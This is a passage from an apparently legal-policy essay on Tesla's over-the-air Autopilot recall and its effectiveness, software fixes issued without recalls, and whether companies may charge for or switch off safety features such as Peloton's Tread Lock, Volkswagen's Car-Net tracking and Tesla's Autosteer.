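After a series of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars, every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla described the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" might not be enough to prevent misuse. The system worked as designed, and the fault lay in how people were likely to use it.

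NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes in Tesla's update:

1. Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who overrides the steering by accident also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows and the driver notices. With it off, the cruise control keeps running, and the driver may think the car is still steering.
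2. Autopilot demands more attention as the car approaches traffic controls off the highway.
3. It monitors the driver more closely just after the driver switches it on.
4. Drivers whom the system repeatedly catches not paying attention lose Autopilot for a week.
5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text is larger and sits higher on the screen.

The fourth change uses the maker's power to switch off a feature as a safety measure. Unlike losing an airbag, which leaves a rider worse off, losing Autopilot for a week may well make a driver safer.

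On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation because Tesla had filed the recall. The same day it opened query RQ24009 into whether the recall had worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes, spread across all three of its crash groups, in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records that Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. That part was the one-pull setting, which was off by default in cars already on the road. NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving.

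Tesla had also sent out updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes, but did not include them in the recall. NHTSA had raised these conditions with Tesla before the recall, so it asked Tesla to justify leaving them out. It had asked much the same question in 2021.

The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years later. NHTSA has not publicly found the remedy adequate or demanded a better one.

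### What a completion rate measures

By January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, leaving 23,728, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure was already 89.7% in the first quarterly report, in May 2024, less than three months after Tesla began notifying owners. In the last quarter of 2025 Tesla remedied only 1,858 more cars, and at that pace the rest would take more than three years. Some will never get the update, because a fleet of two million going back to 2012 must include some wrecks, although Tesla listed no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported.

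Ordinary recalls have much lower completion rates. NHTSA told Congress that by the fifth quarter, owners had brought in for repair only 60% of the vehicles that major carmakers recalled between 2014 and 2018. Tesla had reached 98.4% by the same stage. GAO, Congress's audit office, cites a NHTSA figure of 69% for passenger vehicles. CarPro reported an estimate by Recall Masters that by February 2026 makers had repaired about 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025. CarPro called that unusually high for a first year. These figures cover different vehicles and periods, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

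Tesla's own recalls also vary in how quickly and completely cars get fixed. In one rear-camera recall, Tesla had fixed 305,941 of 356,309 cars (86%) four years after first writing to owners, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V00D* (2026). In a later rear-camera recall, it had fixed 27,177 of 27,185 cars after 17 months, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V718* (2026). The slower recall probably needed workshop visits.

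Software updates largely solve the problem General Motors had in *Comstock* of getting brake repairs to the affected cars. But a completion rate counts installations, and an installed fix may not work. Volvo recalled 413,151 vehicles in May 2025 over rear-camera software and installed the fix in 92.56% of them. In December it had to replace the recall with a new one, which reset the completion count to zero, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. Polestar needed three successive remedies for the rear cameras of 27,816 cars.

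A mechanic can check whether a camera shows a picture, but a version number doesn't show whether Tesla's update changed how drivers behave, as it was meant to. A car counts as remedied once it has the software, even if the owner has never found the one-pull setting. A maker can also rewrite a software fix in its next update while the car remains on the completed list, whereas a new brake hose stays as the mechanic left it. Tesla, for example, later altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring in the third change.

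### What would show that the fix works

The 20 later crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because we would also need to know how far people drove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers had 100 relevant crashes in 1 billion miles on Autopilot before the update and 20 in 250 million miles after it. The rate would have fallen by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.08 crashes per million miles. But if the update did nothing, we would expect 25 later crashes, and chance alone would produce 20 or fewer nearly one time in five, so nobody could tell from those figures whether the fix had worked. With ten times the mileage, and 200 crashes where 250 were expected, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

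In a May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed to do this calculation properly. They included the miles driven in each week after the recall on Autopilot with the remedy, on Autopilot without it, and with Autopilot off. The update took months to reach everyone, so cars with and without it can be compared over the same weeks, which is fairer than comparing the periods before and after the recall. The comparison gets weaker with time, because by autumn 2024 fewer than 3% of the cars lacked the update, and owners who go that long without updating are probably unusual in other ways.

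The miles with Autopilot off matter because of the week-long suspensions. If Tesla suspends the least attentive drivers, crashes per Autopilot mile will fall even if those drivers crash just as often when they steer for themselves. A drop in crashes on wet roads might also come from Tesla's separate hydroplaning update rather than the recall. NHTSA asked Tesla to state the expected and actual crash reduction from each such update.

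Crashes are rare, so NHTSA also wanted evidence about driver behavior. It asked how many attention warnings and suspensions drivers had received each week, how many cars had the one-pull setting on, and how Tesla had tested each change on people. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. If Tesla had designed the remedy around crash prevention, it should have had such a prediction ready.

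The most damaging evidence so far comes from NHTSA's own test centre. Its testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between updated and older cars in when the driver warnings began. The test was narrow, covering only the start of the warnings under one condition, but it directly measured what the recall was supposed to improve, and its result does not depend on mileage.

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving, called the recall an attempt to pacify the regulator and said Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy" (Transport Topics, *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). NHTSA's evidence supports the complaint about the opt-in setting, but it does not yet show that the five changes together made little difference.

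Tesla may have data that would show whether the update prevents crashes, but it asked NHTSA to treat its whole first reply as confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) explains that, as a result, no public version exists. Information about individual crashes is also limited. In September 2026, Lambert's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* reported that driver assistance was engaged when a 2024 Model Y left a Missouri interstate, according to a filing that Tesla had redacted. The public therefore knows exactly how many cars have the update but very little about whether it prevents crashes.

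### Updates that never became recalls

In 2026 NHTSA closed two Tesla investigations in which the company had sent updates and filed no recall.

One NHTSA investigation concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a parked car a short distance by phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, out of millions of uses. The cars mostly hit parking gates, bollards and parked cars, and nobody was hurt. In two cases snow had blocked the cameras and the software had not detected the blockage. Tesla sent six updates between January and November 2025 to improve detection of blocked cameras and moving gates. NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026 because the incidents were rare and minor.

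The other investigation covered 695,000 Teslas and examined braking for no apparent reason while the driver was using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within a few seconds on a fast road. NHTSA found reports of the problem in about 25,900 cars but no collisions. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low.

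Tesla had sent two updates aimed at the braking in February and March 2022, soon after the investigation opened. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in early 2026, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The updates seem to have worked, though NHTSA also noted that complaints had tended to coincide with news about the problem, so part of the fall may be due to fading publicity. NHTSA still recorded the case as closed "without a manufacturer action". In both cases it added that closing an investigation is not a finding that no defect exists.

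By contrast, Tesla recalled 218,868 cars in 2026 because the rear camera could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. Tesla knew of no collisions, but the cars violated a federal standard for what drivers must be able to see when they reverse. No such standard covered sudden braking at speed, so NHTSA had to judge how dangerous that behaviour was. It is odd that owners with a slow camera got a recall while thousands of drivers whose cars braked suddenly on the highway did not. But the camera standard served its purpose, because regulators didn't have to argue about how much risk was too much.

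The camera case is also the best example of an update causing the defect. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) traces the fault to software version 2026.8.6. Engineers noticed the delay in a test car on 10 April and stopped the release, and Tesla began sending out a corrected version the next day. It decided on 27 April that the fault required a recall. By the time it filed the report, more than 99.92% of the cars had the fix, leaving at most about 175 without it. Tesla recalled the cars even though it had built all of them more than two years before the faulty version arrived. The Kansas rule on post-sale warnings requires a defect dating from manufacture, so it would be hard to apply to these cars.

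A circuit board in some 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars could fail and disable the power steering. Tesla began sending a software fix in October 2023 but did not file a recall until February 2025, according to *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (Jiemian News, 2026). For about 16 months, owners were receiving the fix without formal notice of the danger. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 after complaints had clearly fallen, and said it would keep monitoring the results.

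The missing paperwork has mattered most for Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA is concerned that the software fails to detect when glare or airborne dust has degraded the cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. Almost two years later NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

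Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told investors in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem with glare. NHTSA (2026) reviewed that statement when it closed the earlier stage of the case. If the update had come with a recall, Tesla would have had to identify the cars covered and report every quarter how many had received the update.

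Smith predicted that companies with connected products would find it hard to stay unaware of problems. This case partly supports that prediction, since Tesla moved quickly after its report. But Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA suspects that crashes went unreported as a result.

### Is "recall" the wrong word?

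A recall by software update doesn't require owners to return their cars, despite what the word "recall" suggests, and the fix may be in place before they hear of a problem. In the rear-camera case, Tesla planned to mail its letters to owners on 3 July, 12 weeks after it began sending out the fix. Nearly all the owners who opened one would have read about a fault their cars no longer had.

Needless recall letters waste owners' attention, as needless app notifications do. A headline about two million recalled cars also suggests a scandal, even if a software update fixed them overnight. A company might respond by calling its safety fixes improvements or delaying them.

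But this complaint is about the name and the timing, and a new name would not change the legal duties. The duty to file arises from the defect, however the maker fixes it, as NHTSA said about updates in its 2021 letter. Exempting over-the-air fixes from the process would be a much bigger change, and the speed of updates is a weak argument for it. Speed helps only if the fix works, and regulators or makers had more to do after each of the Volvo, Polestar and Autopilot recalls.

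The stronger objection is that the line between fixing a defect and making an improvement is unclear, and that a company which updates its software every few weeks cannot run a recall each time. NHTSA seems to accept this in practice, since it let six Smart Summon updates and two braking updates pass without a recall. But if a maker quietly sends a fix and waits, then years later, complaints may have stopped and the regulator may see no hazard left to act on. That is a good outcome if the danger was always small, but if it was large, drivers who encountered it before the fix were never warned.

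### What silent fixes would hide

If makers could send safety fixes without notice, most owners would be just as safe on the day the fix arrived. Owners whose cars it did not reach would lose the most. In the Autopilot recall, up to 23,728 cars are in that position, and their owners may learn only from a letter that they need to connect the car to a network. Second-hand buyers would also have no recall to look up.

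Drivers also need to know how a system has failed in order to use it safely. Someone who learns that Autopilot keeps cruise control running after an accidental nudge of the wheel can watch for it, with or without the update. An unannounced fix that changed when the car warns or slows down could itself surprise drivers.

Without a recall report, people already injured by the defect would lose evidence. The report includes what the maker knew and when, such as Tesla's note that it learned of the camera fault on 10 April. The tort claims in the previous section depend on those dates, and an injured driver would otherwise have to sue first and hope to find them in the company's files.

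Without a recall, the regulator would also lose its means of following up. NHTSA opened its query on Autopilot because the recall had a defined defect, a list of cars and a remedy it could test. It could still open a new investigation into a silent fix, but it would have to start by asking the company which cars have the update, as it is doing with Full Self-Driving.

The car could show the notice on its own screen when it installs the fix, with a plain account of the fault, instead of the owner getting a posted letter 12 weeks late. The maker could then post letters only to owners whose cars have not updated. It would still report to NHTSA, file the quarterly count and face a possible query, and it could also publish a measure of whether the fix was working.

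## May a company charge for a safety feature or switch it off for non-payment?

In the United States, a company may generally charge for a safety feature, and may switch it off when the customer stops paying, unless a law requires the feature. The clearest limits apply to carmakers, which must repair recalled cars free of charge and may not disable equipment that federal standards require. Those limits don't cover many driver-assistance features or most connected products other than cars. Companies have mostly set their own rules for these, and Peloton and Volkswagen softened theirs after public anger.

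### Peloton's treadmill lock

Peloton makes exercise machines with screens that stream classes for a monthly fee. In May 2021 it recalled its Tread+ treadmill, which cost more than $4,000, and stopped selling it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, reported one child's death and more than 70 incidents (CPSC, 2021). Owners could return the machine for a full refund. Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised for resisting the regulator's request for a recall.

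In June Peloton sent out a mandatory update that added Tread Lock, a passcode meant to stop other people, such as children, from starting the belt. The lock worked only for members, who paid $39 a month. The update also put "Just Run", the mode for running without a membership, behind the lock, so owners who did not pay could no longer use the treadmill at all.

Peloton blamed "current technical limitations" for the subscription requirement and gave every Tread+ owner three months of free membership, according to CBS News' *Peloton turned a free feature...*. Engadget's *Peloton's Tread+ temporarily needs a subscription* reported that one owner still complained the machine would be "a paperweight" without a subscription. By August Peloton had opened both the lock and Just Run to everyone. SlashGear's *Peloton Treadmill Update Will Soon Remove Controversial Limitation* noted that the free months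 had covered the time the work took, so few owners, if any, had to pay just to use the lock.

Some owners accused Peloton of using safety to sell memberships, according to Gizmodo's *Peloton Tread Owners No Longer Need a Subscription*. The technical explanation is plausible, since Peloton fixed the problem in about two months. Releasing a members-only lock in June was probably safer than leaving every machine unlocked until August. Peloton's mistake was to require a membership before offering one for free.

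After a subscription lapsed, the treadmill was also much less dangerous than the Klim vest. A locked belt cannot hurt a child, so an owner who refused to pay lost the use of an expensive machine but put nobody at risk. Locking the product is the better way to cut off a customer, although it won't work for a product people need to keep using, such as a car.

Charging for a safety fix also discourages customers from accepting it when they can refuse. Software recalls reach far more cars than workshop recalls do, largely because owners have to do so little. A $39 bill would give some owners a reason to keep the product offline, which would leave them with the dangerous version.

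### Volkswagen and the expired trial

On 23 February 2023 a man attacked Taylor Shepherd in her driveway in Libertyville, Illinois, and stole her 2021 Volkswagen Atlas with her two-year-old son inside. Shepherd was pregnant. The thieves ran her over as they fled, badly breaking her pelvis. When the 911 dispatcher asked whether she had Volkswagen's app on her phone, she said yes, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois family couldn't get GPS data for carjacked vehicle with son inside*. The app was part of Car-Net, a service that can lock a car remotely and show its location.

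Her free trial had ended. The family's legal complaint, excerpted in Harper's (2024), alleges that Volkswagen's representative confirmed that the car could be located, but told a sheriff's deputy that someone had to pay $150 first. When the deputy said it was a matter of life or death, the representative allegedly replied that requiring payment was company policy and there were no exceptions. The bill was paid with the family's credit card at about 4:25 pm, 50 minutes after the theft, according to the timeline in Law & Crime's *'Profits over people'*.

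The boy was safe. A worker at a business in Waukegan saw the thieves abandon him in a car park, called 911 and kept him away from the road. Accounts differ on whether the location data helped deputies find the car, but the worker found the boy. The harm the family can most easily trace to the delay is therefore their fear while they waited.

Volkswagen said that a contractor handled such calls under a procedure for emergency requests from the police and had followed it successfully before. A spokesperson called this case "a serious breach of the process" (Taylor, 2023, *Volkswagen's car tracking firm demanded $150 to renew expired subscription*). By the company's account, the representative was wrong to say there were no exceptions. Volkswagen also announced that it would offer the tracking service free for five years.

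In November 2023 the family sued Volkswagen of America and Verizon Connect, the contractor, for negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress, seeking more than $50,000. Volkswagen moved the case to federal court in December. Verizon Connect asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it, and in February 2024 the family dropped the company from the case but kept the right to sue it again. The family filed an amended complaint against Volkswagen, which had until 15 March to respond. The docket in Justia's *Shepherd et al v. Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2023) ends in February 2024, and no ruling or settlement seems to have become public since.

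Volkswagen's best defence is that it didn't create the danger, since courts rarely require a company to rescue someone from a criminal. The family's best answer is that Volkswagen had an emergency procedure, and a company that takes on a task must usually carry it out with reasonable care, as with a voluntary recall. Shepherd could add that she believed she had a working app. Her claim is harder because the delay caused distress, not physical injury, and courts are often cautious about negligence claims for distress alone.

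The case for an emergency exception is strong whatever the court decides. Locating stolen cars for free in emergencies would probably not deter many people from subscribing, because subscribers also pay for everyday functions such as remote locking, and very few will ever need the police to find an abducted child. Christopher Covelli, deputy chief of the sheriff's office, said most carmakers willingly give the police a location once officers confirm that the situation is urgent. If so, most of the industry already makes this exception. Volkswagen had one too, but a contractor's employee either did not know of it or did not apply it. An override built into the software, which any employee could use when the police called, would depend less on one person's training.

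### Tesla removes Autosteer

In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer, its lane-centring feature, on new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America. It had already dropped the feature from the cheapest versions in October 2025, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Removes Autosteer From All Model 3 And Model Y Trims*. New cars still came with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the other half of Autopilot, and a 30-day trial of Full Self-Driving. After that, buyers who wanted the car to steer itself had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving for $99 a month.

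Until 14 February buyers could instead pay $8,000 once, which equals nearly 81 months of subscription, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. European buyers still got basic Autopilot with the car. Existing owners kept the features that came with their cars, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot, Now Wants $99 A Month To Give It Back*. But a driver can now lose lane-centring when the trial ends or they cancel their subscription.

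Tesla gave no reason for the change. One possible motive is Elon Musk's pay, which depends partly on reaching 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving. Tesla reported 1.74 million in October 2026, including people who had bought the system outright (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*). Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, suggested that Tesla may have been responding to California, which had threatened to suspend its licences because it considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. But Tesla could have renamed the feature without removing it.

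Other carmakers also charge monthly for driver assistance. According to Stumpf's *Car Buyers Don't Like Subscriptions*, by April 2026 General Motors was charging $20 to $40 for Super Cruise after a free trial, and Ford and Rivian were charging $49.99 for their systems. General Motors earned $235 million from Super Cruise subscribers in 2025. Tesla is unusual in charging for basic lane-centring, which Toyota includes on a Corolla costing less than $25,000.

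Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* argues that lane-centring is a safety feature because it reduces fatigue and keeps cars in their lanes. Tesla has long said that its owners are safer when they use Autopilot. If that is true, Tesla now charges $1,188 a year for protection that it used to include. Otherwise, the subscription is less serious, but Tesla's safety claims misled people.

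### Does lane-centring prevent crashes?

The most detailed evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. IIHS (2024) distinguishes emergency features from partial automation. Automatic emergency braking, an emergency feature, acts only when a crash is likely, and most drivers leave it on all the time. Partial automation combines lane-centring with adaptive cruise control, and drivers switch it on when they want it, mostly on highways. The institute's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats.

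Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, first looked for a benefit in insurance claims. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, the reduction was 13% with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25% when cars also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction. The claims did not record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so the many minor collisions in town could have hidden a benefit on highways.

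Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, tried to find that hidden benefit. She used police reports from 17 states on the same models and counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were:

- 49% lower with collision warning and emergency braking
- 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well
- 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist

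That looks like a real benefit. For every 100 such crashes among unequipped cars, there would be 46 with adaptive cruise control and 38 with ProPILOT Assist, about 17% fewer than with adaptive cruise control. Crashes in which a car left its lane were also 44% less common among Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention than among unequipped ones.

But the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane-centring works only when the car is following another vehicle, so something else about these cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Cicchino found that the difference was greatest in the dark, and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. Other research by the institute suggests such headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. She found that partial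 automation had no significant effect on the BMWs' lane-departure crashes on any type of road.

The cars studied were from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may work better. Neither study could show whether drivers were using the system when they crashed, so a modest benefit on highways remains possible. Cicchino concluded that regulators and drivers should not mistake partial automation for a safety feature.

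Some evidence points the other way. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that analyses data pooled by carmakers and the government, found that emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%. It also found that systems that steer the car back towards its lane reduce crashes in which a single vehicle runs off the road. But that result combines lane-departure warnings, lane-keeping assistance and lane-centring, so the benefit may come mostly from the occasional corrections of lane-keeping systems rather than from continuous steering.

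Lane-centring counts as a safety feature if its failure or absence raises the risk of injury, and the evidence differs for each. Its failure can injure people because drivers come to rely on it, as the Autopilot crashes showed. There is no good evidence yet that drivers without it are less safe. On present evidence, a Model Y buyer who never subscribes has therefore probably lost only a convenience. A driver who has grown used to the car steering may be at greater risk when the subscription ends, at least for the first few trips.

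Tesla's change might also make some subscribers less safe. A buyer who wants only lane-centring must now subscribe to the whole Full Self-Driving package, which NHTSA is still investigating. Whether these drivers are safer depends on how well Full Self-Driving performs and how closely they supervise it. The studies of older Nissans and BMWs provide little evidence about either.

### What a carmaker may not switch off

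American law does set a minimum for cars. A carmaker may not sell a new car without the equipment that federal safety standards require. After the sale, under 49 U.S.C. 30122, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), a manufacturer may not "knowingly make inoperative" any part of a device installed to comply with those standards. The rule also binds distributors, dealers, repair businesses and, since Congress amended it in 2015, rental companies. This section does not prohibit owners from disabling their own equipment.

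The rule makes an exception when the company reasonably believes that nobody will use the car while the equipment is off, apart from testing during repairs. A carmaker that cut off a required feature over an unpaid bill could hardly rely on this, since it would expect the customer to keep driving. The word "knowingly" would not help much either, because a company that deactivates a feature from its own servers knows what it has done. The Secretary of Transportation can define "make inoperative" and grant exemptions, but without an exemption a carmaker could not lawfully sell required equipment as a monthly subscription.

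The rule protects only equipment that a standard requires. Automatic emergency braking has the best record of preventing crashes, but for now it is mostly outside the rule. NHTSA issued a standard for it in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the standard requires new cars and light trucks, among other things, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

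Carmakers had until September 2029 to comply. Their trade association called the standard "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive, and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA reported that current systems struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars Until 2031* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline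 stands until NHTSA adopts a new one.

Carmakers already include emergency braking as standard equipment on almost all new light vehicles, but they do so voluntarily. On a natural reading of section 30122, a carmaker could put the emergency braking in today's cars behind a subscription without breaking that rule. The rule would probably not protect cars built before the deadline, even after it passed, because carmakers did not install the braking in those cars to meet the standard.

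| Feature | Position in the United States, December 2026 | May the maker charge monthly or cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-view camera | A federal standard requires it | No |
| Automatic emergency braking | Required from September 2029, or 2031 under the proposal | Probably yes, on cars built before the deadline |
| Blind-spot warning and lane-keeping assistance | Part of NHTSA's plans for its star ratings | Yes |
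| Lane-centring | No requirement | Yes |
| Locating a stolen car | No requirement | Yes, though police emergencies may create duties |

The star ratings encourage carmakers to fit features but do not require them to. NHTSA decided in 2024 to rate blind-spot features, lane-keeping assistance and pedestrian emergency braking. It then delayed the change until the 2027 model year at the industry's request, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). Other laws may limit what a company can do with an unregulated feature. A customer who paid for lane-centring could sue for breach of contract if the company removed it, and the rules on post-sale warnings might apply if a lapse created a danger.

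### Should companies be free to charge?

Companies that charge separately for features argue that buyers should not have to pay for things they do not want. A driver who rarely drives on highways gets little from lane-centring, and a lower price may help someone replace an old car with a newer one that has emergency braking. Separate pricing also means that the people who value a feature most pay most of the cost of developing it. If companies had to include every feature, some would raise prices and others would develop fewer.

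This argument works best when leaving a feature out saves money. A carmaker saves money by omitting a radar unit, but it saves almost nothing by locking software already running on hardware in the car, and the driver goes without protection. Tesla seems to be locking software in this way, since any new Model 3 or Model Y can run the 30-day trial. It may still need to recover the cost of writing the software, but it could do so through the price of the car, as Toyota does with the Corolla.

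Competition puts some limit on the terms a carmaker can set, because buyers who dislike Tesla's can buy a Honda Civic, which has lane-keeping assistance as standard. That limit is much weaker after the sale, because a driver whose subscription price goes up has already bought the car. Musk has said that the price of Full Self-Driving will rise as its abilities improve.

Paid protection is also unequal. A fee of $99 a month takes a larger share of a poor driver's income than a rich one's, and it is high relative to the value of an old car. A feature that belongs to the car passes to later owners, who tend to have less money than the first, while a subscription ends when the first owner stops paying. Subscriptions do have the advantage that a second owner could buy a feature the first owner declined, if the car has the hardware. This advantage would be greater if the monthly price fell as the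 car aged.

The strongest argument against charging is that it leaves people who are not customers less protected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency braking prevents $6 of expected harm a month to the driver and $5 to other people, and the maker charges $8. A driver who considers only the personal benefit will decline. Each month, this forgoes $11 of protection, $5 of it for other people, even though providing the feature would take the maker very little extra work. Better warnings would not solve the problem, because a fully informed driver would make the same choice.

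The insurance data suggest that the benefit to others is large. In the BMW study, emergency braking and collision warnings cut claims for damage to other people's vehicles by 13% and claims for damage to the driver's own car by 7%. These percentages have different baselines, so they do not show how the dollar benefit is split between drivers and others. But preventing a car from hitting the one in front also protects the people in that car. MITRE also found that emergency braking for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%.

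If a car hits a pedestrian after its emergency braking was switched off for non-payment, the driver is probably at fault but may have little money or insurance. The pedestrian could sue the maker for defective design, arguing that leaving the feature on was a reasonable alternative that would have cost almost nothing. The maker would reply that the driver knowingly declined the feature and that cars without it were acceptable for decades. That reply is weaker now that nearly every new car has emergency braking. Any liability waiver the driver accepted should also matter less against the pedestrian, who never agreed to it.

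This problem is much less serious for lane-centring, because nobody has shown that its absence injures bystanders. Tesla's change is therefore a weak example of a paywalled safety feature, though some critics treat it as the clearest one. Charging monthly for emergency braking would be a much stronger example, and 49 U.S.C. 30122 would probably not stop a carmaker from doing that before 2029 or 2031.

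Publicity may be enough to deter companies from withholding safety features over payment. Peloton waived its fee within weeks of the complaints, and Volkswagen offered five free years after its refusal made national news. A carmaker would expect far worse coverage if a car with deactivated brakes killed a child. But publicity works after something has gone wrong, and it works best when the story is easy to tell. If a subscription raised crash rates by a few percent across a million cars, no single crash would reveal the increase.

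Congress or NHTSA could close the gap by protecting emergency features that carmakers fit voluntarily, as well as those that a standard requires. The main objection is that carmakers might then fit fewer of them, since they could never charge for them later. That seems unlikely for emergency braking, which is already standard almost everywhere. The risk is more serious for newer features that carmakers are still deciding whether to include. For these, a narrower rule might do less harm by letting a carmaker charge for a feature from the start, but not begin charging for one it had supplied as part of the car.

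## Can terms of service remove these duties?

A company can use its terms of service to limit most of what it owes a customer who has only lost money. It can limit much less when someone is physically hurt, and the terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. But terms also help a company indirectly, because they are evidence that an injured customer knew about the update or cut-off and consented to it.

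### The clauses that matter

For a safety feature, the most important clause is the one that lets the company change or end the service. In&motion's American contract lets it end the licence "for any reason or no reason", and clauses like this are common. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) quotes Amazon's 2018 terms for Alexa, a voice assistant that runs on Amazon's own computers, which let Amazon change or discontinue any part of it "at any time without notice". Drivers who accepted the terms of Uconnect, the connected service in Fiat Chrysler cars, agreed that they might be unable to call 911 while a remote update was installing. Google told customers who did not want automatic updates on its Nest home devices that "your remedy is to stop using the Product".

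Other clauses limit what the company pays when something goes wrong. Under American sales law, most goods carry an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, but the seller can usually disclaim it. Companies also exclude consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the failure, such as missed work, and cap their remaining liability. Amazon limited the liability of Alexa's licensors and service providers to $50, and Nest's cap was twice what the customer had paid. Under Nest's formula, a rider who had paid In&motion $120 for a year's rental could recover at most $240 after a crash.

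An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and companies usually combine it with a ban on class actions. Few people will bring a claim on their own over a $12 fee. Arbitrators' decisions also set no precedent, so judges get fewer chances to decide what a company owes when a safety feature lapses.

Finally, rules on permitted use govern how customers may use the product. Tesla's 2017–18 warranty, for example, was void if the owner did not install software updates after being notified. A network connection makes such rules much easier to enforce. Car rental companies had long restricted driving out of state but rarely knew who did it. After they began fitting GPS trackers, one renter who expected a bill of $259.51 had to pay $3,405.05 for crossing state lines.

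Almost nobody reads these clauses. Crootof cites research by Yannis Bakos and colleagues, who found that only one or two online shoppers in a thousand opened a product's licence agreement for at least a second. Courts still generally enforce the terms, and a customer can't escape them just because they were non-negotiable.

### The car that would not start

Lenders who finance cars for people with poor credit sometimes install a starter-interrupt device, which lets them keep the car from starting after a missed payment. Crootof, drawing on New York Times reporting from 2014, describes parents who could not drive a child to the emergency room, people stranded in dangerous neighbourhoods, and drivers whose cars cut out while idling at an intersection. One man said his car was routinely shut down even when he was up to date with his $362 monthly payments. He had to rig the starter with a screwdriver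 to get home.

Lenders used to have to send an agent to repossess a car. The agent could not "breach the peace", and in some states an owner could stop the repossession by objecting. Because repossession was also expensive, lenders often phoned first and negotiated. A lender that can disable the car remotely avoids that expense and has less reason to phone. Crootof argues that if disabling the car then causes an injury, four bodies of law are each unlikely to help the customer.

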